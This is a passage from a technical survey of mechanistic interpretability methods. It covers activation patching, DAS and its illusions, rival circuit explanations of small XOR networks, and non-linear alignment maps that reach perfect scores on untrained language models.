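In the central calculation of their reply, Wu and colleagues apply the connected-part test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as a genuine carrier. The connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains. They conclude that the test would wrongly classify the third unit as an illusion.

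However, the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.447. A patch uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference between the two states and once to write it back, so the effect scales with the square of the direction's length. Since 0.447² is 0.2, this accounts for the entire loss. Rescaled to length one, the direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching along it gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention that the original experiments rescaled the direction, but state that rescaling would make the loss larger.

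The corrected calculation is also a problem for the other side. The connected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies along the same line, so patching along it also restores the full effect, and the test doesn't single out the direction that Makelov and colleagues designed as an illusion. With a single linear output there is only one connected line, and patching along it always has the same effect as patching the whole state.

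The toy network matches the GPT-2 case only if we treat its first two units as the MLP layer and its third unit as the residual stream that bypasses the layer. Patching the mixed direction in the first two units gives an output of 5, but patching only the connected part of that direction, which is the second unit, gives 1. Patching both units completely produces the state (5, 0, 1) and also gives an output of 1.

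The argument from multiple descriptions therefore holds only in part. A rotation that mixes the MLP layer with the residual stream can turn an illusory direction into a genuine one, but a rotation inside the layer cannot, since it changes neither the layer's total effect nor the set of directions that the output matrix ignores. Calling the MLP direction an illusion assumes that layers and heads are meaningful units of explanation. Makelov and colleagues accept this assumption and defend it on the grounds that heads and MLP layers tend to do different work.

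The geometric argument also still holds. It is normal for a direction to have a disconnected part, and the learned direction in the residual stream has one too. The MLP direction differs in that most of its effect depends on its disconnected part.

The objection about the 4.2% is right that nobody should report such a direction as the place where GPT-2 stores name positions, but it is wrong to dismiss the result. For GPT-2, a fall of 46.7% is around 1.6 logits on average, far from the nearly undecided network in the example with 0.505. Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on single attention heads in layer 8 and got an IIA of 0% for every head, including 8.6, which had the largest noising effect of all 144 heads when others measured the circuit. They took the zeros to mean that the heads share the information. IIA can thus be low for a component that supplies only part of a signal, so a low value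 can't show that the MLP direction has no effect worth explaining.

### States outside the natural range

The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the toy network in the state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask how often interventions create such states and when this matters in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Christopher Potts co-wrote both that paper and the reply.

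Their first result is that swapping coordinates between natural states is guaranteed to produce a natural state only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values is itself natural. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property. Suppose instead that the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r, and that one state lies r to the right of the centre and another lies r above it. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point √2 · r from the centre, outside the disc. We saw an example in the equality network, where patching unit 4 alone produced a pair of values that no input could.

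Grant and colleagues then measured how far three kinds of intervention move a language model's states from natural ones: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and patching with Boundless DAS in the setting of the Alpaca study. They used the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one cloud must travel to turn it into another. For all three, the modified states were further from natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

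An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if its differences from a natural one do not affect the rest of the network, but harmful if it makes the network produce its answer through a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, the sum of three ReLU units decides between classes A and B, with any positive sum meaning A. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states gives a sum of 0.5, so the network answers A, but all of the 0.5 comes from the third unit. The output confirms the hypothesis that this difference vector carries the class, even though the network produces it by a mechanism it never uses on natural inputs.

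A hidden pathway can also have no effect in the contexts a researcher tests but change the answer in others. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a context variable to the example. The patched network outputs A when the variable is small, but switches to a third class when it is somewhat larger, even though no unpatched run produces that class at those values.

As a safeguard, they suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. In the example, this turns off the third unit and brings the sum to 0, so the apparent success disappears. But the correction can also remove effects that used no hidden pathway. It brings the other B state's sum to 0 too, even though that state's patch had activated only the first unit, as natural class A inputs do.

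Whether an unnatural state is harmless depends on what we use the patch to claim. In the toy network, patching along the mixed direction produces the unnatural state (3, 2, 1), and patching the third unit produces another, (1, 0, 5). They differ from the natural state (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4) and (−4, 0, 0) respectively, and neither difference affects the output. Both patches are harmless if we claim only that the hidden layer as a whole carries x, but patching along the mixed direction misleads us if we claim to know which unit carries x. We cannot use distance from natural states to decide which patch to trust here.

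Grant and colleagues propose reducing the distance between patched and natural states during the search for a subspace. For each patch, they average the natural states from inputs on which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patched state is supposed to have. They then add a penalty for the patched state's distance from this average. In the Alpaca setting, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

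On simulated hidden states with two relevant features, they tested a version that uses only the penalty. The earth mover's distance along those features fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with this version, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on classes spaced differently from those in training. A smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful differences.

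Another way to avoid the problem is to choose subspaces without optimizing for the effect of a patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible, so that values from different inputs can be combined more freely, and then patches them in the residual stream. This should exclude mixed directions like the one in the toy network, where the patched part and the rest both depend on x. It would also exclude the third unit, because the first unit holds a copy of the same number.

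### Patching the whole state as a reference

Comparison with the whole layer exposed the MLP direction, and Tanyel and Ayvaz turn that comparison into a general method in *Whose Effect Is It?*. A whole-state patch involves no learning and copies everything the network computed at the site, so they use its effect to measure what the network itself produces there. If patching a learned subspace has a larger effect, the excess needs to be explained.

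They start by asking how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output per unit of movement in each direction. To first order, meaning that we treat the rest of the network as linear over this range, the effects are

whole state: w·Δ
one direction d of length one: (w·d)(d·Δ).

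If we split the state into orthogonal directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. A part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has a negative effect.

Take Δ = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), so that only the first coordinate affects the output.

| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (3, 4) | 3 |
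| Direction (2, 1)/√5 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Direction (−1, 2)/√5 | (−1, 2) | −1 |

The best direction, (2, 1)/√5, lies halfway between w and Δ. Patching along it moves the first coordinate by 4, although the two inputs differ there by only 3. The extra 1 comes from the second coordinate, which the output ignores, and patching along the remaining direction as well cancels it. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that (2, 1)/√5 isolates a variable better than the first coordinate does.

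For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

½ (w·Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖),

which is ½ (3 + 5) = 4 in the example. It exceeds the whole-state effect unless Δ and w point the same way. If they are at right angles, the whole state has no effect but some direction still does, and this is the geometry of the GPT-2 illusion. For many pairs, let M be the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. The average effect of direction d is then dᵀMd. The whole-state effect is the sum of M's eigenvalues, and the best direction's effect is the largest one.

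In the toy network with three units, the mixed direction has an effect of 4, the same as the whole state, so it shows no excess. The formula gives a maximum effect of about 8.3, which would take the output to 9.3 for a source input of 5. A search that rewards larger effects would overshoot the right answer.

### How the training goal produces the excess

The usual DAS loss reaches zero only when the patched network gives the predicted answer with probability 1, so the search can keep lowering the loss by increasing the effect, even after the patched output has moved as far as the source input would move it.

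Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state reproduces the source run's answer exactly. They trained single directions on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With the usual loss, patching the direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect in each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state. They then retrained from the same random starting directions, this time to match the effect of the source input instead of exceeding it. The median difference from the whole-state effect was 3%. Since the networks, inputs and starting directions were the same, the excess must come mainly from the training goal.

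They could also predict its maximum size without training anything. If θ is the angle between the average state change and the direction the output depends on, the largest effect is ½ (1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of 3.3. The predictions were typically within 2% to 6% of the measured maximum in every model except one, whose architecture limits the size of its logits.

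Earlier layers are harder to analyse because a patch at one word leaves other routes to the output unchanged. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites, each a combination of a layer and a part of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS had a significant effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive one. Such a null result could also mean that the site works only together with another, as in the AND case earlier, so they had also patched each site jointly with one other part of the sentence. Most of the effects at these sites were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect of changing the input.

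The training goal mattered here too. Directions trained to match the whole-state effect at their own site had effects close to it, while those trained to match the total effect of the input exceeded the whole-state effect. Removing the excess therefore requires measuring the whole-state effect first.

Much of the excess depends on attention. One prompt was a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source review replaced the two positive words with negative ones. Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the total effect, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86%. In some test pairs, the DAS patch made the final token attend much more to that word. When the researchers froze all later attention patterns at their values in the base run, the DAS effect fell to 9%. Across all the sites tested, freezing attention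 removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

### CausalGym and the limits of the comparison

The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods by how far their patches shift the answer on 29 grammatical tasks, and DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. If a higher score means that a method has located a variable more accurately, DAS has found something that copying the whole state misses.

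Tanyel and Ayvaz first found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, a bug that affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Fixing the bug brought simple methods, such as probes and the difference between class averages, close to the whole-state score on the affected tasks. DAS stayed above that score on all 19 in each of the five model sizes they reran.

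Better places to patch do not explain DAS's lead over whole-state patching. A reconstruction of the benchmark's results in six models compared the two methods at the places where DAS did best. DAS's lead there was 1.02 to 1.08 times the entire gap between the two methods' scores, because whole-state patching did about as well at those places as at its own best places. The benchmark also has a control that subtracts each method's score on a task with arbitrary labels. With this control, DAS did better than whole-state patching on the typical task only in the two smallest of nine model sizes.

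The reanalysis leaves some of the benchmark's conclusions intact. CausalGym used DAS to trace how information about a word like "no", which permits a later "any", moves through the network. Whole-state patching has its largest effects along the same path. But in later layers, DAS still has an effect at the first word, where whole-state patching has almost none. A researcher relying on DAS alone would therefore conclude that the information stays there longer.

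IIA would often hide these differences, because once both methods change every answer, an effect three times too large scores the same as one of the right size. However, a single score above 100% can be noise. A published sentiment direction scored 109.8%, where whole-state patching gives exactly 100%. In a new run it scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%.

Whole-state patching is a fair reference only if the variable of interest is the sole difference between the two inputs. Otherwise it also copies other differences, which may counteract the variable's effect and make the reference too low. Some CausalGym pairs, for example, replace "senators" with "minister", which changes the noun as well as its number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess stayed about the same, so the change of noun had not caused it.

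Other experiments need inputs that differ in several ways. In the multiple-choice task of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, patching the whole state copies information about the source's letters along with the position of the correct option. A subspace that does better than the whole state on such pairs may have separated the two variables, as DAS is meant to do. To measure how far the subspace's effect on position exceeds that of the whole state, we would need additional pairs with the same letters and a different position.

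### Testing whether the network uses a direction

Testing on new inputs is necessary because it can detect directions that fit accidents of the training prompts, but it can't detect a dormant pathway that every prompt makes available. The MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on unseen names and templates, and in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments the excess persisted on unseen IOI templates in all 13 models where they could test it.

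Comparing the direction's effect with that of the whole component, on pairs that differ only in the variable, is the most useful single check because it requires no further training and few extra runs. If the whole component has an effect and the direction exceeds it, the direction may be genuine but its score too high. For example, the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 scored 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole component. Makelov and colleagues had trained the direction to shift the logit difference as far as possible, so some excess is unsurprising. If the whole component has no effect, as with MLP layer 8, a successful patch along one direction is not evidence that the network uses the component.

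The connected-part test then helps explain the discrepancy, as long as we rescale the connected part to length one and stay within one component. Freezing attention can reveal another source of excess effect. Even with both tests, we still need evidence about where the signal comes from and where it goes. The case for the residual-stream direction is strong mainly because the heads that should write the position do write along it, and because it is close to the direction that the name movers' attention responds to most.

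These checks cannot rule out that MLP layer 8 contains two position signals that cancel each other. To find evidence for them, a researcher would need ordinary prompts on which the signals don't fully cancel, so that patching the whole layer changes the answer. If they cancel on every prompt, the layer passes no information about name position to the rest of the network, and it would still be wrong to conclude from the subspace patch that GPT-2 relies on this layer to choose the name.

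## Small XOR networks: many explanations pass the same test

Patching could not decide between the two explanations of MLP layer 8. Statisticians would call this a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data, however plentiful, are compatible with only one value of it. Suppose that

y = a·x1 + b·x2,

and that x1 and x2 are equal in every observation. Then a = 3 and b = 0 fit the data exactly as well as a = 0 and b = 3, because only the sum a + b affects y. A million more observations of the same kind would not help, but a single one with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 would settle the matter. In interpretability, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests.

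### Enumerating the candidates

Nobody can list every possible explanation of GPT-2, so Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained multilayer perceptrons small enough that they could list every possible explanation of them. They trained these networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They used the two approaches that researchers take with larger networks. The first is to find a circuit and then ask what it computes. A circuit passes if it makes no errors on the task, and an interpretation of it passes if we can map its neurons' activations to zeros and ones so that every neuron behaves like its assigned logic gate. The second approach, also used in DAS, is to start from an algorithm and look for the part of the network that implements it. The algorithm passes if its IIA is perfect.

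Uniqueness can fail in two ways on each route, and it failed in all four. Several circuits had zero error, single circuits had several consistent interpretations, several algorithms reached a perfect IIA on one network, and one algorithm fit several places in that network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the result as "overwhelming non-identifiability" and says that the number of valid explanations grows dramatically with the size of the network. The enumeration also found incompatible explanations for random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes, so training does not produce the surplus.

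### Several circuits and several readings

A hand-built network shows how the first two failures come about. It has four hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

and it answers 1 if h1 + h2 + h3 − 2·h4 is greater than 0.5.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
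| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We can keep some of the units and set the others to zero in 16 ways, and six of these still give the right answer on every input. Two of the six are minimal, meaning that removing any more units breaks them. One consists of units 1 and 2, and the other of units 3 and 4. They are the same size and share no units, so we can't use zero error or minimality to decide which is "the" XOR circuit.

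In the circuit with units 1 and 2, unit 1 is active only on (1, 0) and unit 2 only on (0, 1). The output can be read as an OR gate, which is the more natural reading, or as an XOR gate, because the two units are never active together on a real input. For each unit, we can also let activity stand for 0 instead of 1, which changes the gates but not the fit. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 consistent readings. Patching both units at once, from sources that activate them, rules out half of these, because the circuit then outputs 1, as an OR gate would and an XOR gate would not. The four remaining readings differ only in which state we call 0, which seems unimportant.

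### Two algorithms with an IIA of 100%

Rival algorithms are a more serious matter. Consider another network for XOR, with two layers of two units:

u = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), v = ReLU(x2 − x1)
o = ReLU(u + v), n = ReLU(u − v − 1)

It answers 1 if o − 2n is greater than 0.5.

| Input | u | v | o | n | o − 2n | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
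| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "either alone" algorithm has the variables P (only x1 is 1) and Q (only x2 is 1), and outputs "P or Q". We align P with u, where 1 means true and 0 or 2 means false, and Q with v. The "not both" algorithm has the variables V (at least one input is 1) and W (both are 1), and outputs "V and not W". We align V with o, where any value above 0 means true, and W with n.

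Let the base be (1, 0) and the source (1, 1). Copying u from the source changes u from 1 to 2. The second layer becomes o = 2 and n = 1, and the answer changes from 1 to 0. The first algorithm predicts this, because P is false on the source and Q is false on the base. Copying n instead gives o − 2n = 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is again 0, as the second algorithm predicts when W becomes true.

Both algorithms have an IIA of 100% across all patches. These cover 16 pairs of base and source for each variable and, for each algorithm's joint patches, 64 combinations of a base with two sources. Joint patches can expose errors that single-site patches miss, but there are none here.

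More patches of this kind can't separate the algorithms, because they never make conflicting predictions about the same patch. The first algorithm covers only interventions on u and v, and the second covers only interventions on o and n. We also can't move them to a common layer. The second layer is in the same state on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it can't represent P, and in the first layer we can't tell from either unit alone whether at least one input is 1.

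They also cannot be successive steps of one computation. P and Q are both false on (0, 0) and (1, 1), but V differs between these inputs, so no rule could compute V from P and Q. The network can compute V because u is 0 on (0, 0) and 2 on (1, 1). The "either alone" algorithm discards this difference, which the definition of causal abstraction allows because the difference has no effect on the final answer after any aligned patch.

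The fourth failure, finding several locations for one algorithm, is often harmless. An algorithm whose only variable is "x1 and x2 differ" reaches 100% whether we patch the whole first layer or the whole second layer, because the second layer gets its information from the first. The boundary variables in Alpaca likewise appeared at two token positions. Finding two locations needs an explanation only if neither passes information to the other.

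### Two inputs that are always equal

A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that causal abstraction can endorse an explanation that is plainly wrong. In its example, X3 copies the input X1, and the output X5 copies X3. A second input, X2, does not affect the output. We consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The high-level model is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before.

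We can also align Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5. This alignment passes every test, even though it wrongly suggests that X2 drives the output. On the input (0, 0), for instance, setting X3 to 1 makes the network's output 1, and setting Y2 to 1 does the same in the chain. The error shows only on an input outside the permitted set, such as (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 but the chain starts from X2 = 0 and predicts 0.

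The post takes this as a sign of a fundamental limitation, and says the definition by Geiger and colleagues has it too. What the theory implies depends on what we count as a variable. If X1 and X2 are separate variables, we can intervene on X2 alone. The chain predicts that this will change the output, but it doesn't, so the alignment fails. The post's test never makes this intervention, because it intervenes only on the intermediate variable and always supplies equal inputs.

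If we instead treat the pair (X1, X2) as one variable with two possible values, as a footnote to the post allows, then "take the value of X2" and "take the value of X1" are the same function. The alignment correctly identifies Y1 only as the value the two inputs share. Calling Y1 "X2" adds a claim that isn't in the alignment. The same problem arises in the regression with x1 = x2, where the data determine a + b but don't constrain a alone.

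One commenter proposes adding the condition x1 = x2 to the explanation. The post's author replies that the condition guarantees correct predictions but doesn't make the explanation mechanistically right. That is fair, but we could also repair the explanation with a single run on (1, 0). If such inputs never occur in practice, we can still patch only the site that holds X2, though this puts the network in a state that no ordinary input produces.

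Another commenter shows that, for any finite set of inputs, one can build a second network that behaves identically on that set but breaks the abstraction on one further input. No definition could prevent this, so anyone claiming that a network implements an algorithm has to state which inputs the claim covers.

### Whether one explanation is needed

Some researchers accept several explanations of the same network as long as each helps to predict and control it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this view into a framework in which an explanation is a simplified stand-in for the network. We judge the stand-in by how well we can use it to answer a stated range of questions, such as what the network would output if we set an activation to a given value. Identifiability still matters, because two stand-ins that work equally well for those questions may give different answers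 to others.

The two-layer XOR network mostly supports the pragmatic view. Someone who wants to control the answer through u and v can use the "either alone" algorithm and will never be wrong. But that algorithm may not suit a different use, such as diagnosing a fault. Suppose further training weakens the weight on n from −2 to −1. On (1, 1) the sum becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and the network computes OR instead of XOR. The "not both" algorithm makes this fault easy to understand, because W no longer overrides V, whereas the "either alone" algorithm has no variable for n.

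Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, raise this point against a purely pragmatic standard. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. A pragmatist can therefore accept several explanations, but has to state the purpose of each.

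### Rival circuits as variants of one mechanism

A second reply is that rival circuits may be different samples of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers the most thorough evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on random words in a pattern such as "A B C D … A B C", which the model should continue with "D". They grouped the words into four bands by how often they appear in the training data, added a control condition that mixed the bands, and ran an automatic circuit search three times for each condition.

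The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, and their functions hardly differed:

- Connections found for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all five and the full circuit.
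- Swapping the model's internal state between words of different bands gave an IIA of at least 94% in the four larger models.

The last result is the weakest, because these swaps copied the whole residual stream at the final position in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. A control experiment makes the other two more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the same procedure found circuits that shared only 21% of their connections, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

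Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between an unstable search, circuits that are not unique, and a network with several independent pathways. Their data support the first two but do not settle whether the third also applies.

In the XOR network with four hidden units, this reply holds only for the circuits' outputs. The two minimal circuits give the same answer on all four inputs, so they would be interchangeable in a transfer test. But they have no shared core, and they compute different intermediate results. The circuit with units 1 and 2 does not distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), while the circuit with units 3 and 4 does not distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0). If we set both inputs to 0.4, the first circuit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Agreement on the task is therefore good evidence against specialised circuits, as in the Pythia study, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism.

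Results from other language models are mixed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the surface form of several tasks, such as the number of people in a prompt. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of reported neuron groups in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

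Mahale (2026) challenges the reply in *Explanation Multiplicity*. He returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices in the circuit search, such as the type of ablation and the performance measure, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. The resulting description placed the behaviour mainly in early layers with a large circuit in 41% of cases, and mainly in late layers with a small circuit in 28%.

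Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015, and he concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. But many of them barely do the task. A third of the sample had only ten connections, and accuracy at the low end was about 51%, so these are failed circuits more than rival explanations. At the top of the range, circuits were right on 95% of prompts and agreed with each other on 92%, hardly more than the 90.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. These circuits mostly fail on different prompts, which leaves open whether they share a mechanism.

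*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing single circuits or single readings is ill-defined when each circuit has many readings and many circuits implement each reading. It instead compares the whole families of circuits that implement each reading. With this approach, we would not count the eight readings of the small XOR circuit as eight discoveries, but it would not help us choose between two different algorithms.

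### Stricter criteria

We could also demand more of an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends basing the extra demands on why many explanations fit. If the data are too limited, we should restrict the candidates, for instance to simple ones. If the network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough, we should test the network further with targeted interventions.

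On the XOR networks each remedy gets part of the way. Minimality cuts the working circuits from six to two and then has nothing more to say. A joint patch halves the readings. For the two algorithms, the useful demand is that one explanation cover both layers. Neither algorithm does so, but a longer one does, with a variable U that has the values 0, 1 and 2 in place of P:

V = (U ≥ 1 or Q)
W = (U = 2 and not Q)
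answer = V and not W

It agrees with the network after every patch at either layer. The two shorter algorithms are simplifications of it. The first drops V and W and merges two values of U, and the second drops U and Q. Both are therefore true at their own level of detail, but it would be a mistake to present either as the algorithm that the network uses.

But the longer algorithm has one variable for every hidden unit, so it is barely simpler than the network. For a large model, a criterion this strict would leave us with no explanation short enough to be useful.

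### Stating the assumptions

If the tests alone can't single out an explanation, researchers rely on further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state these assumptions, as is usual in econometrics. An economist who claims that a policy raised wages has to state the conditions under which the data would show this. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the measure captures the behaviour in question.

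They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if an assumption fails.

To show the need, they audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, chosen by hand and rated by one person. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three did so partially. The other two were critiques of existing methods, including the study by Makelov and colleagues.

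A larger audit of 30 papers, with two raters, again found no section on assumptions. But the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear, so this result adds little to the smaller audit. The number of papers that used a score in place of an argument was 19 under a strict rule for settling the raters' disagreements and 26 under a lenient one. The raters' kappa was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

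The audit also undervalues tests described in different terms. It criticizes Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit includes every pathway, but their completeness criterion tests much the same thing, and they reported that the circuit did badly on the hardest version of that test.

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to be more precise by naming the quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that these interventions cannot tell apart. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for each claim. In roughly half of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method had shown, for instance when a paper concluded from a patching result that a component "encodes" something or that it had found "the" circuit. The result depends on how one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues attribute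 it more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

Their format suits the two-layer XOR network well. A researcher using it to report the "either alone" algorithm would state that the algorithm predicts the answer after any swap of u and v among the four binary inputs, and that the report makes no claim about the second layer. This disclosure would have shown readers where to look for another algorithm, though it would not have led them to the "not both" algorithm itself.

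## Untrained language models that pass the test for an algorithm

The rival explanations of the XOR networks used alignment maps simple enough to check by eye, with a unit or a layer for each variable. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such simple maps. DAS allows any rotation of a layer's state, and a researcher could allow any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used invertible functions as alignment maps for the IOI task. These maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

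### From rotations to reversible networks

Where DAS uses a rotation, Sutter and colleagues used an invertible function φ:

z_b = φ(h_b), z_s = φ(h_s), h_new = φ⁻¹(z_new),

where z_new takes some coordinates from z_s and the rest from z_b. They built φ from reversible layers. Each of these splits a vector into two halves, p and q, and computes

p′ = p + f(q), q′ = q + g(p′),

where f and g are small neural networks. Subtracting g(p′) from q′ gives back q, and subtracting f(q) from p′ gives back p. The layer is therefore invertible however complicated f and g are, and stacking more layers makes the map more flexible. As in DAS, training adjusts only the map.

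The high-level model for IOI has a single variable, the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is Kristi, who is named second, so the answer is "Juana". If the source sentence has the other order, patching the variable should change the answer to "Kristi". The score compares only the first tokens of the two names, so guessing gives about 50%.

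Sutter and colleagues patched the middle layer of Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task during training, but with the non-linear map, the untrained versions of all four reached a perfect IIA. The map also fitted the fully trained versions of the two small models, though less completely. This may be because the states of such small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information in them harder to extract.

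The depth of the map mattered most early in training. The 410-million-parameter model begins to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight reversible layers had a near-perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. A map with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting from word frequencies and ignoring the context. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. The eight-layer score therefore can't be used to tell whether the model has learned the task, though the linear score gives some evidence of it.

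Sutter and colleagues tested five versions of this model, trained from different random seeds, and could not align one of them with the algorithm even when they used a complex map. They suspect they had not tuned the map's training well enough.

### Why a free map fits any algorithm

A small example shows where the high scores can come from. Suppose a network computes the logical "and" of two binary inputs. Its hidden state is h = (x1, x2), and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.5. The proposed algorithm first computes E = eq(x1, x2) and then answers "E and x1". This algorithm gives the correct answer on all four inputs, but the network never compares x1 and x2.

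With the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 0), setting E to its source value changes it from 0 to 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". No linear patch can produce this answer, because patching along a single direction raises h1 + h2 from 1 to at most 1.21, and copying the whole state lowers it to 0.

A free map can produce it easily. We number the four hidden states and map each to its number, written twice:

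(0, 0) → (1, 1), (0, 1) → (2, 2), (1, 0) → (3, 3), (1, 1) → (4, 4).

The first coordinate stands for E, where 1 and 4 mean "equal". Patching it from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 0) gives the pair (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it maps back to. Since the algorithm predicts "true", we choose a state where the sum h1 + h2 is large, such as (2, 1). Of the 12 mixed pairs like this one, we map the three for which the algorithm predicts "true" to states with a sum above 1.5, and the other nine to states with a sum below it. The IIA is now 100% over all 16 patches. However, we had to run the algorithm ourselves to fill in the map, and the network contributes only a threshold on h1 + h2.

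Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that together meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every answer, some state of that layer makes the network give that answer without a tie.
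- The network has room for the algorithm, with a separate neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

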